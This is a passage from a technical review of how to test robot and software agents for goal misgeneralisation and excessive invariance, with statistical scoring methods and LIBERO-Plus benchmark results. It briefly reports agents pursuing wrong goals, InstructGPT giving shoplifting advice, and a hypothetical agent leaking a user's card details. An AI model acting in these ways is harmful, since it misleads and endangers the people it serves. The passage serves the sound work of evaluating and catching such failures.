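| Collect apples and avoid monsters | Episodes of 25 steps, with monsters almost always present | Episodes of 200 steps | Kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone |
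| Work out a sum, asking for any unknown values | Two unknown values in each example | No unknown values | Asked questions such as "What's 6?" |
| Visit coloured spheres in the right order | A partner that knew the order | A partner that went in a wrong order | Followed the partner |

Some of these constants are easy to overlook. Few people would think that the length of an episode could change an agent's goal. Shah and colleagues admit that it is hard to anticipate every relevant kind of variety, and they point out that many of their examples were designed to produce the failure. The table therefore doesn't show how often the failure happens. A tester who can't see the training data can only guess at what was constant.

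When an agent fails one of these trials, the tester also needs to find out whether it pursued the wrong goal or just stopped working. In the sphere task, Shah and colleagues turned the agent's view upside down and it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a failure of capability. When they gave it a misleading partner, it still avoided the obstacles as skilfully as before but visited the spheres in the wrong order. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues counted levels in which the agent died or got stuck separately from levels in which it missed the coin and reached the end. The tester at the hob can likewise distinguish dropping a cup on the way to the ring from placing one neatly on a hot ring.

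Langosco and colleagues give a formal version of this distinction. They ask whether a path τ is more probable if the agent is pursuing some goal, or if it is only following a fixed rule for reacting to what is in front of it. For the first, they average over possible reward functions R, each with a prior probability η(R):

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R)

They average over possible fixed rules in the same way to get p_device(τ). If the reward is low but p_agent is larger than p_device, the failure counts as goal misgeneralisation. They tried this on artificial paths in a 20 by 20 grid. Paths that led efficiently to the wrong square had a 99.99% probability of coming from a goal-directed agent, compared with 6.7% for paths that wandered at random. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so in most tests someone has to look at what the agent did.

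### Excessive invariance in image classifiers

A few years earlier, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) had described a related failure in image classifiers in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. They looked for large changes to an image that left the classifier's answer the same, while most robustness research at the time looked for tiny changes that altered it.

They built a network that can run backwards. It turns a photograph into 1,000 scores, one for each kind of object it can name, plus a long list of numbers that it doesn't use for its answer. They took the scores from one photograph and the unused numbers from another, and ran the network backwards to make a new image. The new image looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same scores as the first. The network's error rate on ordinary photographs was 29.5%, similar to that of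 standard networks of the time. An approximate version of the procedure also worked on a standard network.

Their second experiment resembles CoinRun. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, but gave each digit its own kind of background texture. A standard network made no errors on the training images. When the researchers paired textures with digits at random, its error rate was 87.83%, close to the 90% expected from guessing among ten digits. In another version, a single pixel at the edge of the image indicated the digit, and removing that pixel raised the error rate from zero to 73.80%. The digits were still legible, but the networks had learned to ignore them.

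The researchers also changed the training so that the unused numbers would contain as little information about the digit as possible. With the same network design, this cut the error rate from 57.09% to 34.73% in the pixel version, and from 73.71% to 59.99% in the texture version.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) then showed that training for one kind of robustness can worsen another. They altered images of handwritten digits just enough for people to read them as different digits, and kept only the images for which this worked. When they changed a small number of pixels, an ordinary network agreed with people's new reading on 80% of the images, while five networks designed to resist small changes agreed on 27% to 58%. In another set, where every pixel could change by up to 0.3 on a scale from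 0 to 1, the ordinary network agreed on 33% and the robust networks on 0% to 19%.

Another network was mathematically guaranteed to give the correct original answer for 87% of test images, however anyone altered the pixels, as long as none changed by more than 0.4. On 100 images altered within this limit, it gave the original answer 96% of the time, but its answers matched people's only 63% of the time. On 50 images that one of the researchers altered by hand, they matched 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it assumed that no change of that size could turn one digit into another.

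Their argument for a trade-off starts from that assumption. Let ε* be the size of the smallest change that turns a particular image into a different digit. Because size is a poor guide to meaning, some harmless changes, such as shifting the whole digit sideways, are larger than ε*. A network trained to ignore only changes smaller than ε* may still respond to these harmless changes, but one trained to ignore changes larger than ε* will also ignore some that create a new digit. When Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks to ignore larger and larger changes, the networks' labels for the altered digits matched people's labels less and less often.

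### How much of this applies to agents

These experiments are six to eight years old, and many of them used small images of digits. The trade-off also depends on treating changes as harmless because they are small. In domain randomisation, whether a change counts as harmless depends on which factor it alters, so training a robot to ignore the worktop needn't make it less responsive to the ring. Tramèr and colleagues found some support for this. When they also trained their networks on slightly rotated and shifted digits, the networks agreed with people more often, although those trained with large limits still did worse than an ordinary network. For agents, the trade-off is mainly a danger when the list of nuisance factors includes something relevant, such as the colour of the ring.

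Excessive invariance does occur in agents, for example in CoinRun. Some recent robot models have also carried on as before when their instructions changed, and the robot arm that Chen and colleagues trained only on safe tasks completed hazardous tasks almost as often as safe ones.

An agent can also create the problem through its own habits, which a classifier can't do. In *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023), an agent with memory sees a green or purple signal once, at the start of a maze, and has to reach the goal of the same colour at the far end. After training, it takes one route for green and another for purple, so its location reveals which goal is correct and it no longer needs to remember the signal. When the researchers added a patch of ice that pushed the agent from one route to the other, its performance fell sharply because it could no longer choose the right goal.

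An ordinary sensitivity trial would have missed this, since the agent responds correctly when only the signal changes. The trial also has to push the agent off its usual route. For example, a robot at the hob might look at the ring once, carry the cup round the left side if the ring is hot and the right side if it is cold, and then decide where to put the cup according to which side the arm is on. The tester could catch this by nudging the arm to the other side halfway through the episode.

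Agents, unlike classifiers, can get feedback on their actions during an episode, but a tester can't assume that this feedback will make up for a cue that the agent ignores. The agent with the misleading partner received its past rewards as input, including the points it lost by following the partner. It kept following anyway and scored far worse than an agent moving at random. This was one agent from 2022, and a newer one might do better.

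### Who decides the right response

Sensitivity trials and invariance tests both require a judgement about the right response. For a sensitivity trial, the tester has to say how the agent's behaviour should change, while for an invariance test, the tester only has to say that it should stay the same. Jacobsen and colleagues make this judgement explicit by defining a nuisance as a change that leaves the correct answer the same, according to a person or rule they call an oracle. A tester who lists the ring's colour as a nuisance factor has misjudged the right response before running any sensitivity trials.

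A formula cannot replace this judgement either. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a distance measure that always put images with the same correct label closer together than images with different labels would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier, because anyone who had one could label a new image correctly by finding the nearest labelled image.

The objection has some force, because "different" is less specific than "the same". In many trials, though, the correct behaviour is clear. CoinRun's designers defined the goal as getting the coin, so the agent should go to the coin, and a cup clearly shouldn't be placed on a red-hot ring. For a UI agent whose task is to archive 214 files, the tester can replace the usual confirmation message with one that says the app will delete them permanently. The tester can then accept any reasonable response, such as cancelling, asking the user or looking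 for the correct button, and fail the agent only if it clicks "Delete". Sometimes the tester need only specify the direction of the change, as in the driving tests that required a car to slow down in the rain without saying by how much.

Where the answer is less obvious, the tester can ask several people before running the agent. Tramèr and colleagues showed their digits to 40 people and counted an image as changed only if at least 70% of them gave it the same new label. Of 100 images with a few altered pixels, 55 met this standard, and in 34 others at least 70% still saw the original digit. People disagreed too much about the other 11 to establish what a classifier should answer. With unaltered digits, everyone gave the same label to 98 out of 100.

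Other disputes are about what the designers wanted, and a larger panel won't settle them. The agent trained to find a yellow line had never had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and nothing in its training made colour less important than shape. Langosco and colleagues call its choice of the gem a failure only if the agent was meant to collect lines. Shah and colleagues discuss a similar case in InstructGPT, an early language model that OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When asked how to steal from a grocery store, it gave detailed advice. It seems to have learned to be informative even when it should refuse. But the people who rated its answers in training had instructions to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred the harmful answer. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the raters had been inconsistent, and Shah and colleagues leave the question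 open.

In such cases, whoever is responsible for the agent should set the rule before the test. If nobody will, the tester can still report what the agent did without calling it a pass or a failure. For example, people may disagree about whether a hob ring at 45 °C is too warm for a plastic cup. The tester can leave that temperature out of the score and compare the agent's behaviour when the ring is at room temperature with its behaviour when the ring is at 300 °C.

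## Scoring behaviour and choosing the number of runs

Testers usually summarise a set of randomised episodes with an average success rate. This average can hide a variant in which the agent nearly always fails. It also leaves out unsafe actions in episodes that end in success, such as placing a cup on a hot ring before moving it to the tray. Testers therefore need several measures, and enough runs to know how far to trust each one.

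### Measures over a set of variants

Suppose the agent runs several times in the reference setting and in each of m variants. Let p₀ be its success rate in the reference setting and pⱼ its success rate in variant j.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Mean success over variants | M = (1/m) Σ pⱼ |
| Drop from the reference setting | p₀ − M |
| Worst variant | The smallest pⱼ |
| Spread within one variant | W = (1/m) Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) |
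| Spread across variants | V = (1/m) Σ (pⱼ − M)² |
| Rate of a named unsafe act | U = episodes with the act / episodes in which it was possible |

W measures how unpredictable the outcome is when the agent repeats the same variant. A variant adds nothing to W if the agent always succeeds or always fails on it, and adds most if the agent succeeds half the time. V measures how much the success rate depends on the variant. When each outcome is either 0 or 1, W + V = M(1 − M). Two agents with the same mean M therefore have the same total spread, but the split between W and V can be very different.

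In this invented example, two robots at the hob have the same mean success over five variants:

| Measure | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Success in the reference kitchen | 82% | 98% |
| Success in the five variants | 80, 80, 80, 80, 80% | 100, 100, 100, 90, 10% |
| Mean over variants | 80% | 80% |
| Drop | 2 points | 18 points |
| Worst variant | 80% | 10% |
| Spread within one variant (W) | 0.160 | 0.036 |
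| Spread across variants (V) | 0 | 0.124 |
| Cup on a hot ring (U) | 6% | 0% |

Robot A drops about one cup in five in every kitchen, and sometimes puts a cup on a hot stove ring. Robot B is nearly perfect except in one kitchen, where it fails at the task but does nothing dangerous. Robot A behaves more consistently across kitchens, but a buyer worried about fires would prefer Robot B.

Published measures also use W and V. Ullrich and colleagues divide the standard deviation within one version of their apps by the standard deviation over all versions. For the two robots this ratio is √(W/(W + V)), which is 1 for Robot A and 0.47 for Robot B. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, score the consistency of repeated runs by averaging (2p − 1)² over tasks. This score equals 1 − 4W, so it is 0.36 for Robot A, 0.86 for Robot B and a perfect 1 for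 an agent that always fails. Robot B is more consistent than Robot A when it repeats a variant, although changes of variant affect it far more.

Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness to a changed environment by dividing the success rate in the altered setting by the rate in the original one and capping the result at 1. The ratio is the same for a fall from 90% to 45% as for a fall from 10% to 5%. The cap also gives a score of 1 to an agent that does better in the variants than in the reference setting, even though that improvement is also a failure of invariance. The difference p₀ − M avoids both problems.

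The worst variant's score is partly due to bad luck. If a robot's true success rate is 80% in all of 20 variants and it runs ten times in each, there is a 92% chance that at least one variant will show six successes or fewer. The tester should rerun the worst variants with new seeds and report the new figures. Luck also inflates V. With ten runs per variant, this robot's measured success rates would have a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points, even though the true rates are identical.

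### Successful runs that take an unsafe route

A robot at the hob might rest a cup on a hot ring for two seconds, then pick it up and put it on the tray. A detector that checks the cups' final positions will record a success. If the robot does this only when the worktop is white, the drop in its success rate between the two worktops will be zero.

NVIDIA describes a milder case in a blog post about its robot-testing platform, RoboLab. A robot had to put all the plastic bottles in a bin. It did, but it also put in an orange, and the episode still technically counted as a success.

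Ullrich and colleagues discuss the equivalent problem in software, where an agent might buy the right flight but also send the user's card details to a third party. A check that covers only the booking would pass that agent. Even their check, which covers the whole state of the apps, can miss actions that leave no trace at the end, such as opening a private message and closing it again.

### Measures along the route

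The tester should therefore score what happens during the episode as well as how it ends. These are some examples:

| Measure | Robot at the hob | UI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint violation | Puts a cup on a hot ring | Deletes files that it should archive |
| Near miss | Carries a cup within 2 cm of a hot ring | Presses "Delete", then cancels at the confirmation |
| Loop | Keeps lifting and replacing the same cup | Repeats the same series of clicks |
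| Invalid action | Reaches for a point beyond the arm's range | Tries to use a button that doesn't exist |
| Detour | Takes a much longer path than usual | Opens an app that has nothing to do with the task |

Counting near misses is useful because violations are rare. A robot that completes 300 runs without a violation may have kept the cups 10 cm from the ring or often moved them within 1 cm of it, and a count of near misses helps tell these cases apart. The tester has to set the distance that counts as a near miss before the runs, since choosing it afterwards could make almost any robot look careful or careless.

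Loops and invalid actions are mostly signs that an agent is struggling. In Ullrich and colleagues' tests, agents averaged 0.20 loops in successful episodes and 1.5 in unsuccessful ones. The invalid actions included clicks with badly written coordinates and commands the agents made up, such as "remove_item".

*RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) logs every time a robot arm drops an object, collides with something or grasps the wrong object. It also measures the gripper's speed, path length and smoothness of motion. Its partial-credit score distinguishes a robot that picks up the right object but misses the bin from one that does nothing.

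To compare whole sequences of actions, Rabanser and colleagues count the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other, then divide by the length of the longer one. Suppose a calendar agent opens Tuesday, selects the appointment, deletes it and confirms. If it also uses the search box in another run, one of five actions differs, and the distance is 0.2. Some of this distance would occur even without a change of theme, because many agents act partly at random. The tester can subtract the average distance between two runs in the reference setting:

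excess distance = D(reference, variant) − D(reference, reference)

An excess near zero means that the new theme changed the sequence no more than chance did.

Violations also differ in severity. Rabanser and colleagues give the worst violation in each run a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and define their safety score as

1 − (probability of a violation) × (average severity when one occurs)

They leave the safety score out of their overall reliability average because a high average could conceal a rare disaster. The safety score can conceal one too, since an agent that does something minor in 4% of runs scores 0.99, the same as one that does something catastrophic in 1% of runs. Reporting a separate rate for each named act is safer.

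### How precise a success rate is

A success rate from a limited number of runs is an estimate, and the Clopper-Pearson interval is a standard way to show its precision. Suppose an agent succeeds in 63 of 70 runs. The lower end of the 95% interval is the true success rate at which 63 or more successes would happen 2.5% of the time. The upper end is the rate at which 63 or fewer would happen 2.5% of the time. If many testers built intervals this way, at least 95% of them would contain the true rate.

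For a 90% success rate over 70 runs, NVIDIA gives an interval of 80.5% to 95.9%. With 1,030 runs, the interval narrows to 88.0% to 91.8%. Having about fifteen times as many runs makes the interval only about a quarter as wide, because its width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of runs.

Many robot tests use far fewer runs than this for each task. Yang and colleagues run each of RoboLab's 120 tasks ten times, which gives a margin of about 30 points either way when a task's success rate is near 50%. They treat these figures as rough and draw their conclusions from averages over many tasks. They recommend at least 100 runs for claims about a single task, which reduces the margin to about 10 points. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of research on robot hands, reaches the same number of runs for tests on real robots. It also reports that one team at the Toyota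 Research Institute uses 50 runs per task and condition on real robots and 200 in simulation, without deriving either number. These give margins of about 14 and 7 points when the success rate is near 50%.

All these figures assume that the tester chose the number of runs in advance. Someone who checks the interval after every run and stops when it looks favourable will be wrong more than 5% of the time. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) presents a test that compares two robot policies and allows for repeated checking. The test needed up to 70% fewer runs than standard methods that fix the number of runs, and partial-credit scores distinguished the policies faster than scoring only success or failure.

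### When no unsafe act occurs

An agent that commits no unsafe act in n runs may still have an unsafe act rate above zero. If the true rate is u and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing none is (1 − u)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05

u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the behaviour appears in none of 60 independent variants, the 95% upper bound on its rate, u, is about 4.9%. With 300 variants, it is about 1.0%. For n clean runs, u is roughly 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs. The bound is one-sided because we only need to know how high the rate might be. The two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval has a slightly higher upper limit, 6.0% after 60 clean runs.

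The number n should count only runs in which the act was possible. In the hob specification, the ring is hot in half of the pairs. If the robot completes 300 randomised runs, one per pair, only about 150 test its caution, so the bound for kitchens with a hot ring is 2.0%, not 1.0%.

If one violation occurs in 300 relevant runs, the upper bound rises to about 1.6%, and the tester has to report that figure. The tester can fix the robot and count another 300 clean runs, but must not keep rerunning the same robot until it produces a clean set.

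### Repeats in the same scene

The calculation assumes independent runs, and ten runs in one scene are not independent. If the glare in a particular kitchen hides the cups, it will probably hide them in all ten runs, so the tester learns little about how the agent behaves in other kitchens.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two sources of uncertainty. Their formula is for tasks, but it works for scenes as well. If the tester samples n scenes at random and runs each one T times, the variance of the average success rate is

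σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nT)

Here σ_b² is the variance of the true success rates between scenes, and σ_w² is the average variance of outcomes within a scene. More repeats shrink only the second term. The first term would remain even if the tester knew the exact success rate in every tested scene, because untested scenes might be harder or easier.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, express the balance between the two variances as the intraclass correlation:

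ρ = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

It is 0 if the scene makes no difference and 1 if the scene completely determines the outcome. Substituting it into the variance formula shows how many independent runs the data are worth:

effective runs = nT / (1 + (T − 1)ρ)

With 20 scenes, 10 repeats in each and a correlation of 0.5, the 200 runs are equivalent to 200/5.5, or about 36, independent runs. If the success rate is 90%, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, compared with 4 points for 200 independent runs. Adding repeats in these 20 scenes could never provide the equivalent of more than 40 independent runs. Spreading the same 200 runs over 40 scenes would be equivalent to 67 independent runs, and using a new scene for every run would give the full 200.

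A correlation of 0.5 is realistic for some tests. Mustahsan and colleagues found values between 0.30 and 0.77 on GAIA, a set of questions that agents answer using tools such as web search. But those values reflect how much the questions differ in difficulty, so a tester still has to measure the correlation between repeats of the same visual variant. This takes at least two runs in some scenes.

It is easy to use the wrong formula here. Mustahsan and colleagues first give a standard error that divides by the total number of runs, as if the runs were all independent, and only later separate the two variances. For claims about new scenes in the example above, that formula would make the margin less than half as wide as it should be.

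The tester can instead resample whole groups of runs, which requires no estimate of the correlation. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) does this, treating all the runs of one model on one task as a group. For the hob, the tester would draw 20 scenes at random from the 20 tested, allowing repeats, and keep each scene's ten runs together. The tester would repeat the draw a few thousand times, calculate the average each time, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

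Resampling fails when there are no violations, because every resample also contains none. The cautious approach is to treat each scene as a single trial. If 20 scenes with ten runs each produce no violations, the overall rate could still be as high as 13.9%, whereas with 200 independent scenes the upper bound would be 1.5%.

What counts as a separate case depends on the claim. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* points out that for a claim about unfamiliar objects, the number of objects matters, not the number of runs. The hob specification has 40 worktop textures. Thousands of random draws from them can give a precise success rate for those textures, but the sample size for a claim about other worktops is still 40.

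### Comparing matched pairs

When a variant and the reference setting share a starting state, the tester can compare the outcomes pair by pair. Here are invented results for 200 starting states, with an oak worktop as the reference and a white one as the variant:

| | Success with white | Failure with white |
|---|---|---|
| Success with oak | 150 | 24 |
| Failure with oak | 8 | 18 |

The robot succeeds 87% of the time with the oak worktop and 79% with the white one. In 168 pairs the outcome is the same with both, so these pairs give no evidence about which worktop is harder. Of the other 32 pairs, the robot succeeds only with oak in 24 and only with white in 8. If the worktop made no difference, these two results would be equally likely in each of the 32 pairs, and a split at least as uneven as 24 to 8 would happen only 0.7% of the time.

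McNemar's test is a quick approximation to this calculation. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend it for comparing two agents on the same tasks, and it works equally well for one agent in two settings. With b and c as the numbers of pairs that favour each side,

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (16 − 1)² / 32 ≈ 7.0

which is above 3.84, the usual threshold for a 5% chance of a false alarm. All 200 pairs still matter for the size of the effect, which is (24 − 8)/200, or 8 points. Its 95% margin is 5.4 points either way. If the tester ignored the pairing, the margin would be 7.3 points.

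The threshold has to be stricter when the tester checks several factors. If none of eight separate factors has any effect, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 34%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.6%. The result for the white worktop would then just miss the threshold.

If 16 pairs favoured each worktop, the test would show no overall difference, even though the outcome changed in 32 of the 200 pairs. The tester should compare that number with how many outcomes change between two runs in the reference kitchen. If those runs also differ in about 32 of 200 starting states, the robot's own randomness is enough to explain the changes. If they differ in only five, the worktop is changing which cups the robot can move.

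A very small test will rarely find a significant difference, so failing to find one isn't evidence of invariance. The tester should state the largest acceptable difference in advance, for example 5 percentage points, and check that the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference lies within that distance of zero. If the outcome changes in one pair of runs in ten, with equal numbers of changes in each direction, this takes about 154 pairs.

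For each starting state in the hob test, the specification calls for 11 runs: two reference runs, one run with every factor drawn at random, and one run for each of eight factors. With 200 starting states, that makes 2,200 runs. To lower the bound for hot rings to 1%, the tester needs 300 fully randomised runs with a hot ring, and therefore 600 fully randomised runs altogether. The first 200 starting states provide 200 of these, so the tester needs another 400 starting states with one fully randomised run each. The total is 2,600 runs, compared with 6,600 if the tester ran all 11 for every starting state.

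### Interactions between factors

The interaction formula for the white worktop and dim light adds and subtracts success rates. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, a benchmark that alters simulated tasks for vision-language-action models, use a different measure, which they call the compositionality gap. Let s₀₀ be the success rate with neither change, s₁₀ and s₀₁ the rates with one change each, s₁₁ the rate with both, and S the sum of all four. The gap is

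Δ = s₁₁/S − [(s₁₀ + s₁₁)/S] × [(s₀₁ + s₁₁)/S]

If we pool the successful episodes from equal numbers of runs in the four conditions, the first term is the share of those episodes that had both changes. The product is the share we would expect if the two changes were independent among those episodes.

One of their models, OpenVLA-OFT, succeeded 85.75% of the time with a new background, 57.30% with a moved camera and 37.70% with both. Its success rate without changes was 97.1% in their main experiment. These four rates add up to 277.85, so

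Δ = 0.136 − 0.444 × 0.342 ≈ −0.016

The formula simplifies to (s₀₀s₁₁ − s₁₀s₀₁)/S², so a gap of zero means that the effects multiply. The new background leaves the model with 88% of its original success rate, and the moved camera leaves it with 59%. If the effects multiplied, both changes together would leave it with 52% of its original rate, or a success rate of about 51%. The actual rate was about 13 percentage points lower.

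The additive formula can give the opposite answer. Changing the robot's starting pose reduced the same model's success rate to 39.10%, and changing both the pose and the camera reduced it to 19.05%. The compositionality gap is −0.009, which suggests that the two changes make each other worse, but the additive interaction is +19.75 points, which suggests the reverse. Both calculations are correct, but the two separate losses add up to more than 97.1 points, so addition predicts a success rate below zero and any real result is higher than that. Multiplying is more sensible when the losses are this large, but a tester should publish all four success rates so that readers can do either calculation.

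The gap doesn't measure how much the changes harm performance. A robot that always fails once the camera moves, whatever the background, has a gap of zero. The formula also uses only success rates, so it can't show whether two changes together make a robot more likely to put a cup on a hot ring. To find that out, the tester has to compare how often the robot does this in the same four conditions.

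### Which factor values go with success

Testing every combination is impractical when many factors vary at once. Yang and colleagues instead work backwards from the outcomes. They vary the factors at random, record whether each episode succeeds, and estimate which factor values are most common among the successes. Writing θ for the factor values and x for the outcome, they use Bayes' rule:

p(θ | x) ∝ p(x | θ) p(θ)

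Here p(θ) is the distribution of factor values before anyone sees the results, and p(x | θ) is the probability of outcome x given those values.

Suppose small, medium and large shifts of a robot's wrist camera are equally common, and the robot succeeds in 90%, 60% and 30% of those episodes. Among its successes, 50% have a small shift, 33% a medium one and 17% a large one. If the shift made no difference, each size would account for a third. A peak near zero in the distribution of shifts among successes is therefore a sign of sensitivity, and a flat distribution is a sign of tolerance.

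Counting is no longer enough when there are many continuous factors, so Yang and colleagues train a neural network to estimate the distribution of factor values given success. Their method handles both continuous factors, such as the distance a camera has moved, and discrete ones, such as the table's material. If the episodes covered some values more than others, they reweight the results to match an even spread. They then draw 5,000 samples from the estimated distribution. In their tests, successes clustered where the wrist camera was close to its normal position, while the external camera could move further.

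The method shows only relative success, so success rates of 9%, 6% and 3% would produce the same distribution as 90%, 60% and 30%. The 5,000 samples add no new evidence, because they come from a network trained on the original episodes. The 95% range that Yang and colleagues calculate from them shows where the successful values lie, not how uncertain the network's estimate is. To check that uncertainty, a tester could retrain the network on resampled episodes and see how much the distribution's peak moves.

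The tester can also set x to an unsafe act instead of success. In the hob example, this would show whether the robot puts cups on hot rings mainly under certain conditions, such as in dim kitchens with a shifted camera. The method needs a fair number of these episodes to learn from, so it suits a robot that often makes this mistake.

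## What such tests have shown in robots and software agents

Robot policies that do well on a standard benchmark can fail badly when a camera moves or the arm starts in a different position. Fei and colleagues measured this with altered versions of LIBERO, a benchmark of 40 simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles household objects. The tasks come in four suites of ten, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. Five of the ten models they tested completed more than 95% of the original tasks, which left little room to measure improvement.

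### Seven kinds of change to the same tasks

Each altered task had one of these changes:

| Kind of change | What varied |
|---|---|
| Camera | The fixed camera's distance (up to twice the usual), its direction from the scene (within cones of 15° to 75°) or its tilt (2° to 10°) |
| Starting pose | The angles of the arm's joints at the start |
| Wording | Extra irrelevant detail, objects described without their names, or more complicated reasoning |
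| Light | Colour, direction, highlights and shadows |
| Background | Textures of the room and the work surface, from a collection of 950 |
| Noise | Motion blur, poor focus, zoom blur, fog or the distortion of textured glass |
| Layout | Extra objects from a set of 416, or a new position for the target |

A language model rewrote the instructions. In one of them, a plate became "the flat surface used for holding food".

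A new starting pose or a moved target calls for a different movement, so low scores for those changes aren't failures of invariance.

These are the success rates, in per cent, for six of the ten models:

| Model | Unaltered | Camera | Starting pose | Wording | Light | Background | Noise | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 |
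| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 70.3 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |
| Average drop, all ten models | – | 62 | 60 | 25 | 30 | 23 | 40 | 30 |

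The success rate of OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of the open-source OpenVLA, fell from 97.1% to 59.7% when the camera changed and to 37.2% when the robot started in a new pose, but only to 92.4% when the background changed. None of the ten models was the most robust to every change. UniVLA, for example, was the most robust to new starting poses but almost always failed when the camera changed.

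Fei and colleagues call their changes modest, which is fair for a 2° camera tilt but not for doubling the camera's distance. Each figure is an average over a whole range of changes, so it doesn't show how small a shift can cause failures. With a narrower range of camera positions, the camera might not have been the worst problem.

They then turned the altered tasks into a fixed benchmark. Starting from 14,000 variants, they removed those that all or nearly all of their baseline models solved, balanced the rest across the kinds of change, and kept 10,030. Removing easy cases makes good models easier to tell apart, but it also means that a score on the benchmark, such as OpenVLA-OFT's 69.6%, doesn't estimate how often a model would succeed over the original ranges.

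The benchmark sorts its variants into five difficulty levels by how many of four models solved them. All four solved the variants at Level 1, and none solved those at Level 5. OpenVLA-OFT is one of the four, so its perfect record at Level 1 and complete failure at Level 5 follow from how the levels are defined. Unlike a severity scale, the levels don't measure the size of a change.

### Inputs that the robots did not use

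A robot can withstand a change because it relies on an input that the change doesn't affect. The camera changes altered the fixed camera, which views the whole scene, but not the one on the robot's wrist. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 59.7% of these episodes with its wrist camera and 16.8% without it. The wrist camera also helped with lighting changes, which lowered the model's success rate by 11 percentage points with it and 27 without it.

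To test how much the wrist camera contributed, Fei and colleagues replaced the fixed camera's image with a black frame. Three models that had coped well with changes in lighting still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of episodes. When both images were black, success fell almost to zero, so the models did depend on vision. π0 also takes images from several cameras, but its success rate fell to 15.8% when the fixed camera changed, so a second camera does not guarantee robustness.

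Rewording the instructions had little effect, which could mean that the models understood the new sentences, picked out a few key words, or paid little attention to the instruction. Key words seemed an unlikely explanation, because replacing an object's name with a description of it hardly affected OpenVLA-OFT. Fei and colleagues therefore gave this model no instruction at all. Its success rate barely changed in the Object suite, and they report a significant drop only in the Long suite, whose tasks have many steps.

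They also ran a sensitivity trial in which the instruction named a different object in the same scene. Success fell nearly to zero. In most of the recorded cases, the robot carried on with the original task. For example, it picked up the alphabet soup when told to pick up the butter, and the cream cheese when told to pick up the milk. It had apparently learned which movement went with which scene, so its steady performance with reworded instructions reflected excessive invariance.

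The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that models tend to ignore instructions completely. The detailed results don't support this for every task. With reworded instructions, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 99.0% of the benchmark's Object tasks but only 53.2% of its Goal tasks. In the Goal suite, the same scene is used with several different goals, so the robot can't infer the goal from the image. The model seems to have used the instruction where it had to, and rewording then greatly reduced its success rate. The average of 79.5% over the four suites hides this difference. The Goal result also makes the experiment with blank instructions puzzling, because a robot without an instruction should have done badly in that suite as well.

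A more recent model has shown a similar weakness on a real robot. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026) trained policies on pairs of skills and objects, such as rotating a carrot by 90° and moving a banana back by 5 cm. π0.5, the successor to π0, and another model, OTTER, were almost perfect on the pairs they had seen. Both failed when the instruction swapped the pairs, for example by asking the robot to rotate the banana. The researchers attribute this to accidental links between skill and object in the small set of demonstrations. They were promoting their own model, which made the swap reliably. They had also trained the other models on few examples, so the result is evidence about models adapted with little data, not about everything π0.5 can do.

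### Training on altered scenes

Training on the same kinds of change raises the scores considerably. Fei and colleagues collected over 20,000 successful episodes in newly altered scenes and used them to train a version of OpenVLA-OFT further. They included six of the seven kinds of change and left out the starting pose. These are the success rates, in per cent, on the 10,030 variants:

| Kind of change | Before | After |
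|---|---|---|
| Camera | 55.6 | 92.8 |
| Starting pose | 21.7 | 30.3 |
| Wording | 81.0 | 85.8 |
| Light | 92.7 | 94.9 |
| Background | 91.0 | 93.9 |
| Noise | 78.6 | 89.3 |
| Layout | 68.7 | 77.6 |
| All variants | 67.9 | 79.5 |

Most of the improvement came from the camera tests. The training scenes didn't repeat the test scenes, but their camera angles differed from the test angles by only 5°, so the 92.8% result may be too optimistic for cameras placed elsewhere. With reworded instructions, the robot still succeeded in only 55.1% of the Goal tasks.

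Other researchers use the same variants to test models that have not been trained on altered scenes. In *RoboSeed*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model called ABot-M0 on LIBERO, then tested it on the variants without further training. Their protocol measures how well ordinary training prepares a robot for unfamiliar changes, whereas the 79.5% comes from a model trained on most of the kinds of change in the test. Anyone ranking the two kinds of result together would need to mark which models had received that training.

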